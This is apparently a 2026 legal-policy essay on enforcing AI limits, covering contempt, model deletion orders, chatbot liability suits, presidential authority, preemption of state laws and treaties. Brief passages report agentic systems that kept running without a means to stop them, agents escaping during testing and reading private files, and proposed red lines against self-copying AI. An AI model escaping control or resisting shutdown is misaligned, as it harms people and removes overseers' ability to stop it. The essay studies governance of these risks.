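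A judge can hold a party in contempt for disobeying an injunction. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. Civil contempt is meant to make the party comply, and the judge can raise a fine daily or jail someone until it does. In 1988 a federal judge fined the city of Yonkers, New York, $100 for the first day it defied a housing desegregation order, and doubled the fine each day after that. An appeals court capped the fine at $1 million a day, and the city council gave in as the fine approached that level. A developer might be willing to pay the fixed maximum penalty under SB 53, but not a fine that kept growing until it complied.

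A judge can hold a company in contempt only for violating a clear order. If an order required OpenAI to keep its self-improving model aligned with human values, OpenAI could say in good faith that it had done so as it understood them, and a judge could not fairly punish it for reading a vague phrase differently. Even a detailed order can be evaded. In Epic Games' case against Apple, a court ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages. Perez describes how Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases and showed users a warning screen meant to deter them. The court held Apple in contempt, and an appeals court agreed but narrowed the remedy. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the text does not cover its conduct.

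If the Supreme Court sides with Apple, judges will have to write AI injunctions even more precisely. For the virus model, the order could forbid release until a named laboratory reports that the model no longer gives working instructions in a specified set of tests. Aviation regulators already set conditions like this. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, and airlines could fly each aircraft again only after completing listed repairs. Perez notes that AI governance has no comparable procedure for returning a halted system to service.

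### Deleting models and banning uses

The Federal Trade Commission has gone further than most courts by making companies destroy models. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, trained facial recognition on its users' pictures without proper consent. Deleting only the pictures would have let the company keep what it built from them, so a 2021 settlement required it to delete any models or algorithms it had developed with the improperly obtained data. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement.

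The agency proposed five such orders between 2019 and mid-2023, including one against Amazon, according to IAPP's *Who you gonna call (and who's gonna call you)?*. Critics doubt that the agency has a sufficient legal basis for these orders without a federal privacy law, and courts have had few chances to rule on the question because most of the companies settled. The orders also punished companies for how they obtained data, so the attorney general in the invented case could not use the same reasoning against a developer that trained a dangerous model on lawfully acquired text.

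A bigger problem is proving that a company has deleted a model. Perez points out that a company can copy a model's weights quickly, and that further training can make the copy hard to recognise. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, but outsiders had no reliable way to check. The threat of prosecution discourages lying but does much less to prevent honest mistakes, since the executive who signs may not know that an engineer left a copy on a backup server.

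Perez argues that an agency could learn to verify deletion through continuing supervision, while a court that issues a single deletion order may lack the access and expertise to do so. Supervisors could, for example, inspect storage records and interview engineers. This would make it riskier to keep a hidden copy, but could not prove that none existed.

A ban on using a system is easier to police than an order to delete a model. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Under a court order agreed with the Federal Trade Commission, which took effect in 2024, the company had to delete its images and the models derived from them, and was banned from using facial recognition in its shops and online stores for five years. Shop staff would probably notice if the cameras started identifying customers again, but nobody would notice an old model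 left unused on a disk. The ban covers only Rite Aid, so other retailers can install similar systems unless another law stops them.

### Damages for harm from chatbots

Victims can also sue for damages after the harm. In a negligence case, they must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused the injury. If ChatGPT counts as a product, they may also be able to sue over a defective design, which in many states does not require proof of carelessness.

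Several suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded six, test these rules. Survivors and victims' families allege that ChatGPT helped the gunman. OpenAI argues that it isn't liable for someone's criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. One victim's widow has argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield the company. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss the new versions as well, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 25 November 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

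An earlier ruling may help the plaintiffs. In May 2025 another federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against Character.AI over a 14-year-old's suicide, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Judges come closest to drawing limits themselves when they extend a common-law duty to a new situation. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Plaintiffs in suits over a mass shooting in Canada want a similar duty for chatbot companies. OpenAI told a federal court in November that it should not have to meet the standard for therapists (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). Its objection has some merit, because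 a therapist knows the patient and can judge a threat in context. But OpenAI can scan conversations on a scale no therapist could, and a court could design a narrower duty for cases the company's own systems have flagged.

These suits can change a company's behaviour before any judge rules. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT but also stopped the chatbot from discussing suicide with users under 18, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. Some plaintiffs now ask for limits as well as money. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that Habib's parents want restrictions on children's access until ChatGPT's safety has been independently verified.

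Damages make a company count the harm it causes other people as a cost, which a penalty fixed by statute may not do. Lawsuits also give victims' lawyers access to internal documents that regulators may never have requested. But damages work more like a price than a red line, because a company that can afford them may continue the harmful conduct. Like other penalties imposed afterwards, they also come too late if a catastrophe is irreversible.

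### Independence, expertise and monitors

Federal judges hold office for life, so a president cannot dismiss one for ruling against the government. Judges also normally explain their decisions in public. A court that restricted Fable 5 would have had to give the reasons that Howard Lutnick's letter left out, and Anthropic could have used those reasons in an appeal.

Judges are less independent in practice when the government invokes national security. The D.C. Circuit deferred heavily to Pete Hegseth when it upheld Anthropic's exclusion. The government can also claim the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence, and courts have dismissed suits over CIA detention because the cases could not proceed without it. A suit over a secret military AI system could be dismissed for the same reason.

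Most judges lack the technical training to assess whether a model is safe, but they can appoint experts and monitors. When Microsoft settled a federal competition case in 2002, the court-approved agreement set up a committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code. The government chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Court supervision lasted until 2011. A similar committee could monitor a developer's training runs and test its models before release. It would be more independent than an auditor chosen by the developer alone, which the White House accord allows.

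A monitor would also speed up enforcement, because it could report a breach to the judge without a new suit. However, a court can normally impose a monitor only after finding a violation or approving a settlement, so a monitor cannot prevent the first breach. A court order also cannot stop a system that nobody can switch off. Perez found 35 incidents in which an agentic system, one that acts over several steps with little supervision, kept running because something needed to stop it was missing. In 30 of them, what was missing was the technology, not the legal authority.

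## Which branch or level of government has the authority

A court can strike down a sensible limit on AI because the wrong body set it. Developers have good reason to challenge a limit on that ground, since they can win without showing that their models are safe. Howard Lutnick's export controls on Anthropic were open to such a challenge. An explicit ban passed by Congress would not have been, though a developer could still have argued that it was unconstitutional.

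Unclear authority also lets each body wait for another to act. Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties urged Congress on 24 September 2026 to create a comprehensive regulatory framework immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). Five days later, the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House accord, and President Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The voluntary review of new models that Trump set up in June has a similar gap. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that nobody knows what happens if the review's 30 days run out before the government and the developer agree.

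A limit that rests only on an official's discretion is also easy for the next official to drop. This is one reason the Lexington Institute's *The Many AI Guardrails We Already Have and the Best Way Forward* prefers statutes to executive orders.

The argument against a clear division of authority is that overlapping authorities can back each other up. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack while Congress was still debating its bills. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, argues in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that the benefit of a federal system is that states can act when Washington does not.

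Giving one body clear authority does not lead to enforcement if that body is unwilling to use it. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Had they succeeded, it would have been clear that only the federal government could set such limits, and it had set hardly any. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

Some invented figures show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that an agency with sole authority would act on a given breach 60% of the time. If three bodies share the authority instead, and each would independently act 30% of the time, the chance that at least one acts is

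1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

Sharing authority is slightly better in this case. But if each body's chance of acting falls to 15% because it expects the others to step in, the chance that at least one of the three acts drops to about 39%. Sharing also helps less when the bodies are not independent, for example when one president appoints all three heads.

### Limits on presidents and agencies

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion that judges still use as a three-part test. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing (Jackson's "zone of twilight"), and weakest when the president acts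 against Congress's will. Truman's seizure fell into the weakest category because Congress had considered giving presidents such a power in 1947 and decided against it.

Even when a statute gives the executive some power, vague wording may not authorise a very large decision. The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and the agency used this phrase to justify a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a change of such economic and political importance needed clear authorisation from Congress. Lawyers call this requirement the major questions doctrine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have no doubt that it would apply to a licensing scheme for AI, a field that attracted over $100 billion of private investment in 2024.

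Courts also used to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, under a 1984 precedent known as *Chevron*. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's reading persuasive, especially if it is thorough and the agency has kept to it over time. Lutnick's claim that using Fable was an export would be less persuasive because his department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. But Congress can still expressly leave a judgment to an official, and courts still defer to many factual judgments about national security.

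*Dalton v. Specter* (1994) makes it harder to challenge a president's decisions in court. Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, arguing that officials had not followed the statute on closing bases. The Supreme Court refused to review the president's decision. The Administrative Procedure Act, which people usually use to challenge agencies, does not cover the president. The justices also held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and that courts cannot review how a president uses discretion granted by Congress. Judge Rita Lin relied on *Dalton* when she rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim, according to the National Law Review (2026). Anthropic won on other grounds, partly because it had also sued the agencies that carried out Trump's directive.

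In February 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 does not authorise tariffs. The Act lets a president respond to an unusual foreign threat by regulating imports, among other things, and Trump had used it to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts added that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. The other three in the majority thought that ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes the majority as sharply divided over the doctrine.

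The passage on emergencies therefore does not bind other courts, though a lower-court judge would probably take it seriously. Six justices agreed on a narrower point. The Act lists many specific powers, and they refused to add an extraordinary one that Congress had left out. Presidents seeking authority over AI will often have to rely on old statutes that do not mention it, so this reasoning could matter even where judges do not apply the major questions doctrine.

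### Could a president ban a class of training runs?

Suppose a president forbids anyone in the United States to train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations, ten times the threshold in California's SB 53, and Congress has passed no new law on the subject.

The president could first claim an inherent power to protect the country. Under *Youngstown*, a judge would ask whether Congress had authorised or refused such a ban. Congress has not authorised one, but it has not clearly refused either, because a bill that dies in committee is weaker evidence of its wishes than its 1947 decision not to let presidents seize plants in labour disputes. The ban might therefore fall into Jackson's middle category, where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power and the outcome is hard to predict. But Truman lost even though the country was at war and needed steel, so the president's lawyers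 would much prefer to rely on a statute.

They would probably start with the Defense Production Act. Besides its powers over orders and surveys, it lets the president "allocate" materials, services and facilities for national defence. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests the government could in theory allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its safety conditions, or order other companies to put different work first. The memo calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Mark and Scher object that the Act exists to increase the supply of things the country needs, not to restrict dangerous ones. A judge applying the major questions doctrine would probably agree with them.

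The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a better basis for a ban than it was for tariffs, because it lists the power to "prevent or prohibit" transactions. But the transactions must involve property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, and the threat must come largely from abroad. The law could cover a Chinese company renting American computers to train a model. It would be much harder to apply to an American company training its own model in Texas. The government could argue that the company has foreign shareholders or uses chips made in Taiwan, but by that reasoning a law about foreign threats would cover most large businesses in the country.

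In a war or national emergency, the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president shut down certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids. LawAI notes that this could arguably cover most of the computers in data centres. No president has used this power, and after *Loper Bright* a judge would not have to accept the government's view that a law about radio equipment covers AI training.

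Export controls could stop a developer from letting foreign engineers work on a model. This would hurt companies that employ many of them, but a team of American citizens could carry on. The president could also refuse to buy from any company that trained a model above the threshold, and might forbid federal contractors to do business with such a company. LawAI thinks courts would probably uphold even the restriction on contractors if it served AI safety. That might be the closest a president could lawfully come to a ban, but a company could escape it by giving up government work and customers who depend on that work.

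So a president probably could not impose a general ban on training without a new statute. LawAI concludes that comprehensive licensing would need one too, as do Mark and Scher. Raul (2026) also argues in *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* that how to govern frontier AI is a major question for Congress. However, he signed a brief supporting Anthropic and was writing about a president who wanted fewer limits.

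An unlawful ban could still work for a while. *Dalton* would not fully protect it, because developers could sue the officials who enforced it, as the steel companies sued Sawyer. But someone has to sue, and courts take time. The steel case reached a final ruling in under two months, while the first of Trump's emergency tariffs lasted about a year. Nobody sued over President Biden's AI reporting rules before Trump revoked them, although the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that they exceeded the Defense Production Act. A developer might also prefer a short pause to a public fight with the president, particularly if its rivals had to pause too.

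Even under a clear statute, regulation could be slow. If Congress told an agency to set the threshold, the White House could take up to 90 days to review the draft rule. The public would usually get another 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review could take 90 more. The agency could also wait over 200 days for approval to collect the same information from ten or more companies. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from parts of this process, so that its rules take effect before developers replace the models they cover.

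The First Amendment would also apply, whichever branch imposed the ban. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms used to build models but not the weights. They also think a licensing scheme could survive if it targeted what software does rather than the views expressed through it. A threshold based on computing operations should be relatively safe because it doesn't depend on the content of the model's output. A ban on publishing AI research would face a much harder test, because the government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

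### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can preempt a state's rules on AI. A federal agency can sometimes do so too, but only through regulations that Congress has empowered it to make. A president's order does not preempt state law. It instructs federal officials and does not bind the public, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Trump’s AI EO Will Be DOA in Court* points out.

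Trump signed Executive Order 14365, on state AI laws, on 11 December 2025. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, explains that the order gave federal officials several ways to act against those laws but did not claim to cancel any of them itself. He finds a legal obstacle to nearly every one of these methods.

| Instruction | Who carries it out | Main obstacle |
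|---|---|---|
| Sue states over their AI laws | A Justice Department task force | Few federal rules on AI exist for a state law to conflict with |
| Withhold grants from states with "onerous" AI laws | Commerce Department and other agencies | Congress set the terms of many grants and did not mention AI |
| Consider a national disclosure standard that overrides state ones | Federal Communications Commission | Its statute covers telecommunications, not AI |
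| Argue that some state laws force companies to deceive users | Federal Trade Commission | A ban on unlawful discrimination does not require false answers |
| Draft a bill to preempt state laws | White House advisers | It has no effect unless Congress passes it |

The attorney general set up the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force by memo on 9 January 2026 (Department of Justice, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). The task force cannot displace a state law by itself. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department first refers the law, then the Justice Department sues, and then a court grants an injunction.

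The first target was a Colorado law that required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and healthcare to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) describes two of its arguments: that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing xAI to change what its chatbot Grok says, and that Colorado was regulating business in other states, because the law applied to any system that affected a single Colorado resident.

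The second argument relies on the "dormant" commerce clause, which bars states from unduly burdening trade between states even where Congress has passed no law. Bullock thinks this argument is unlikely to defeat the best-known state AI laws. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork from other states and said such challenges generally need evidence that a state is favouring its own businesses.

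Two weeks after xAI sued, the Justice Department joined the case. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) says this appeared to be the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's executive order. The department's argument, which did not depend on the order, was that Colorado was violating the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional racial disparities while exempting efforts to increase diversity.

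No court ruled on Colorado's original AI law. On 14 May the governor, Jared Polis, signed a weaker replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. The lawsuits may have led the legislature to act sooner, but Polis already wanted to get rid of the original law. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission proposed declaring in a policy statement that laws like Colorado's are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal regulation (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Colorado had already repealed the law that the proposal singled out (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

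A second case, Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", involves a clearer red line. xAI is challenging the ban in federal court. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the Justice Department had filed in support of xAI and that a judge was considering an injunction. A month later, Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, was among the 26 who asked Congress to act. His state had already set its own limit, which the federal government was using its authority to help remove.

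The threat to withhold grants may have more effect than the lawsuits. The order targets the money left in a $42.45 billion broadband programme after states have paid for their networks. That may be over $21 billion, and states with "onerous" AI laws could lose their share. In a similar dispute in 2025, a federal judge ruled that the Transportation Department could not make its grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. But the broadband statute makes the broadband agency's decisions harder to challenge, and Bullock does not predict who would win. States might give in before any ruling, and a small rural state can less easily afford to lose the money than California can.

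*Youngstown* should help the states here. The Constitution gives Congress the power to spend, and Trump issued his order five months after the Senate voted to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a bill. That vote does not make it illegal for a president to pursue the same aim, but it makes it hard to argue that Congress silently approves.

Congress could settle the matter by statute. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked it to preempt state laws that the administration considers too burdensome. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that under this proposal states could still enforce general laws against fraud and protect children and consumers, but "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". Raul objects that the proposal would replace state rules for frontier models with almost no federal ones.

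As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Representative Lori Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes and that she might go ahead without him.

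Industry groups want a single set of national rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. At a debate on 1 December, its chief executive, Matt Schruers, illustrated the trouble this can cause with online safety laws, some of which require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they need to do so. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that states should keep control of matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia opposed even a three-year ban on state rules,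 because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Fiefia's division is sensible, since Utah cannot protect itself from a dangerous model trained in Virginia. But it makes the federal government responsible for catastrophic risk, and the federal government has so far done the least about it. A federal minimum standard would deal with this better than a full ban on state rules, because California and New York could keep enforcing their own laws if Congress set a weak standard or the president ignored it. Companies would still have to follow more than one set of rules.

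### Does clear authority lead to enforcement?

Clear authority strengthens the limits on AI that its holder wants, but it can also help the holder defeat other limits, as the dispute over Anthropic's contract terms shows. Pete Hegseth used his authority against Anthropic, which had set limits on AI. Both procurement statutes plainly gave him the power to exclude dangerous suppliers, but they differed on what counted as a danger, and he won under the one with the looser wording.

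The European Union offers better evidence that clear authority helps enforcement. The Commission, the sole enforcer of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, was questioning developers within a month of gaining its powers. The national authorities that share most of the work on the Article 5 bans do not appear to have fined anyone. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Commission was dealing with a few famous companies that had reported their own break-ins. Having one enforcer also does not settle how far its power extends, as the dispute over escapes during testing shows.

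Lutnick's export controls had a doubtful legal basis, yet Anthropic obeyed within hours and negotiated instead of suing. Unclear authority can therefore be enough to enforce a limit, at least briefly and against a company that would rather settle. No court ruled on the controls before Lutnick lifted them, so it is still unclear whether he could lawfully impose them again. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing" without explicit authority from Congress. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also dislikes formal approval schemes, but says they at least offer due process and some predictability, unlike the White House's approach.

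Clarity about who has authority seems to matter more for how long a limit lasts, and whether companies can plan for it, than for whether anyone enforces it. Enforcement also requires an official who wants to act, or a second who can if the first does not. In the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, Congress had the Federal Trade Commission write national rules and let state attorneys general also sue companies that break them. A federal limit on AI could work the same way. Companies would have one rule to follow, and a president who disliked it could not stop the states from enforcing it.

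## International agreements on AI limits

A government can do little through its own laws about a dangerous model that a company trains abroad. Most governments are in this position, because nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. An international agreement could cover those two countries, but only with their consent. The main exception is the United Nations Security Council, which can impose duties on every member state without its consent. In 2004 it required all member states to make it illegal for terrorists and other non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could in theory ban certain kinds of AI in the same way, but the United States and China are permanent members, so either could veto the resolution.

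### From signature to enforcement

A government that signs a treaty, for example one that bans developing AI systems able to copy themselves without human authorisation, usually expresses support without yet accepting the duty to comply. Until it formally joins, its only duty is to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on AI treaties, explains. It can end even that duty by announcing that it will not join, as the United States did with the International Criminal Court in 2002.

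A treaty fully binds a state once the state has ratified it, or formally consented to it, and enough others have done the same for it to enter into force. To ratify a treaty, a US president first needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. In 1996 President Clinton signed a treaty banning nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. That treaty is still not in force, because it requires ratification by 44 named countries and several have refused. The drafters of an AI treaty would have a similar problem. Requiring American and Chinese ratification would let either country block the treaty, but if they didn't require it, the treaty could enter into force without covering most frontier models.

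A treaty banning self-copying AI systems would bind governments, while companies mainly answer to national law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that some treaty obligations have no force in American courts until Congress passes a statute implementing them. Congress would therefore probably have to pass a law banning these systems and giving an agency the power to act against developers.

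Somebody has to check that each government complies with a treaty limiting AI. The parties may report on themselves or let an international body inspect them. If a government breaks the treaty, the others can suspend its rights under the treaty, restrict trade with it or ask the Security Council for sanctions. They can sue it in the International Court of Justice only if it has accepted the court's jurisdiction.

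Most weapons treaties let a state leave. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty against anti-personnel mines because they feared a Russian attack, and each withdrawal took effect six months after notice. A right to withdraw makes governments more willing to join, but it means a red line binds each government only for as long as that government wants it to. In an AI treaty, a notice period would be useful mainly as a warning that a government intended to permit something the treaty forbade.

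A political declaration involves almost none of these steps. It differs from a treaty in that the governments don't mean to create legal obligations, whatever they call the document. Two presidents can agree on a declaration quickly, and their successors can drop it just as quickly. Declarations sometimes work. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced parallel withdrawals of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, with no treaty or inspections, and both sides removed many of them. But both leaders wanted most of those weapons gone, and outsiders never confirmed how fully Russia followed through.

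### Appeals by scientists and campaigners

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five limits on AI behaviour. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things.

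The signatories had no authority over any developer, but they proposed a way to enforce the limits. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds. An international audit would determine whether each country's regulations met a common standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. This would give a reluctant government a strong reason to regulate. But the signatories did not specify who would conduct the audit or deny market access, and few countries seem likely to cut off technology trade with the United States.

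The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, has more than 300 prominent signatories, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. They want governments to agree on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The campaign's detailed plan would not have produced an enforceable limit by then, even if governments had followed it. Under the plan, either the General Assembly would invite states to negotiate by that date, or a group of willing governments would announce the start of treaty talks.

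With less than a month left, governments do not appear to have taken either step for AI in general. The campaign reports talks with diplomats from more than 20 countries and six workshops in five countries. Participants kept naming the same six subjects: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This list could help negotiators choose where to start, but sending an official to a workshop does not commit a government to anything.

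For enforcement, the campaign proposes a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It suggests the existing network of national AI safety institutes could help with inspections. Most of those institutes would first need the power to act on what they find.

### The Council of Europe's convention

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. By mid-June 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

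The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by the Council's member states. According to LexBlog, it takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since that requirement was met. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and was still the only party in September. Its ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. If four more signatories, including three member states, had all ratified on 10 December 2026, the convention would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

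The convention sets no red lines of its own but requires each party to assess whether it needs to ban or suspend uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention does not cover national defence. The European Commission (2025) describes two more exemptions. One covers national security, though states must still respect international human rights law. The other covers research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

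That last condition makes the research exemption narrower than the one in the EU's AI Act. If an agent escaped during a test and read strangers' private files, it would plausibly interfere with their right to privacy, even if the developer had not released the model. In that case, a government that had joined the convention could not treat the incident as exempt research.

Each party can also choose whether to apply the convention's principles to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". The declarations on Overheid.nl show that the EU will rely on the AI Act, Norway will apply the principles, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. European companies will therefore gain few new duties. If the United States ratified the convention, it could choose a much lighter approach to its own developers.

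A conference of the parties will interpret the convention and review how governments carry it out. Portfolio notes that it will not be a court and will not be able to impose sanctions. The article uses lawyer Mujib Jimoh's phrase "expressive hard law" for an agreement that is a treaty in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments got credit for signing in 2024, but ratifying would take parliamentary time and might require new legislation. The convention could still help individuals once it is in force, because parties must provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates.

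### Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no treaty and set up no way to verify compliance, and neither country would let the other inspect its command systems. They also left open how much AI may do before that decision, for example in warning a president of an attack under way when there are ten minutes to respond.

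This limit may last without enforcement, because no leader wants to give up the decision. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites it as evidence that rivals can agree on red lines. It is good evidence that they can do so when neither has to make a sacrifice, but a limit on training more capable models would require a large one from both.

Autonomous weapons are harder to limit because armies want them. The person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The laws of war already apply to these weapons, so an attacker must still distinguish civilians from combatants. Governments have debated for more than a decade whether to add specific bans.

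Countries have discussed limits on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, an expert group had agreed on elements of a possible new instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

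Early on 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity.

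The Red Cross has the better of this, because the same countries can block a binding text in 2028. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus. If each of them independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that nobody objected would be

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28%

One government's consent can persuade its allies to agree. But three military powers have already said they oppose a binding protocol, so its chances are probably worse than if we assumed each government decides independently.

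Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside this convention. In 1996 Canada invited governments frustrated with the convention's weak rules on mines to draft a separate treaty, and they finished it within about a year. In October 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, more than enough for a similar attempt. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty and would probably stay out of this one too. The treaty could still stop its members from buying the weapons and make using them more embarrassing for states that don't join.

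### What twenty jurisdictions already ban

Negotiators often build a treaty from rules that several countries already have. Schwab and colleagues tested whether the AI rules of 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer could serve this purpose. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for provisions on general-purpose AI that covered risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. They accepted only original legal or policy texts, recorded where a jurisdiction had no rule, and had outside experts check the results. They found 101 documents, from statutes to national strategies.

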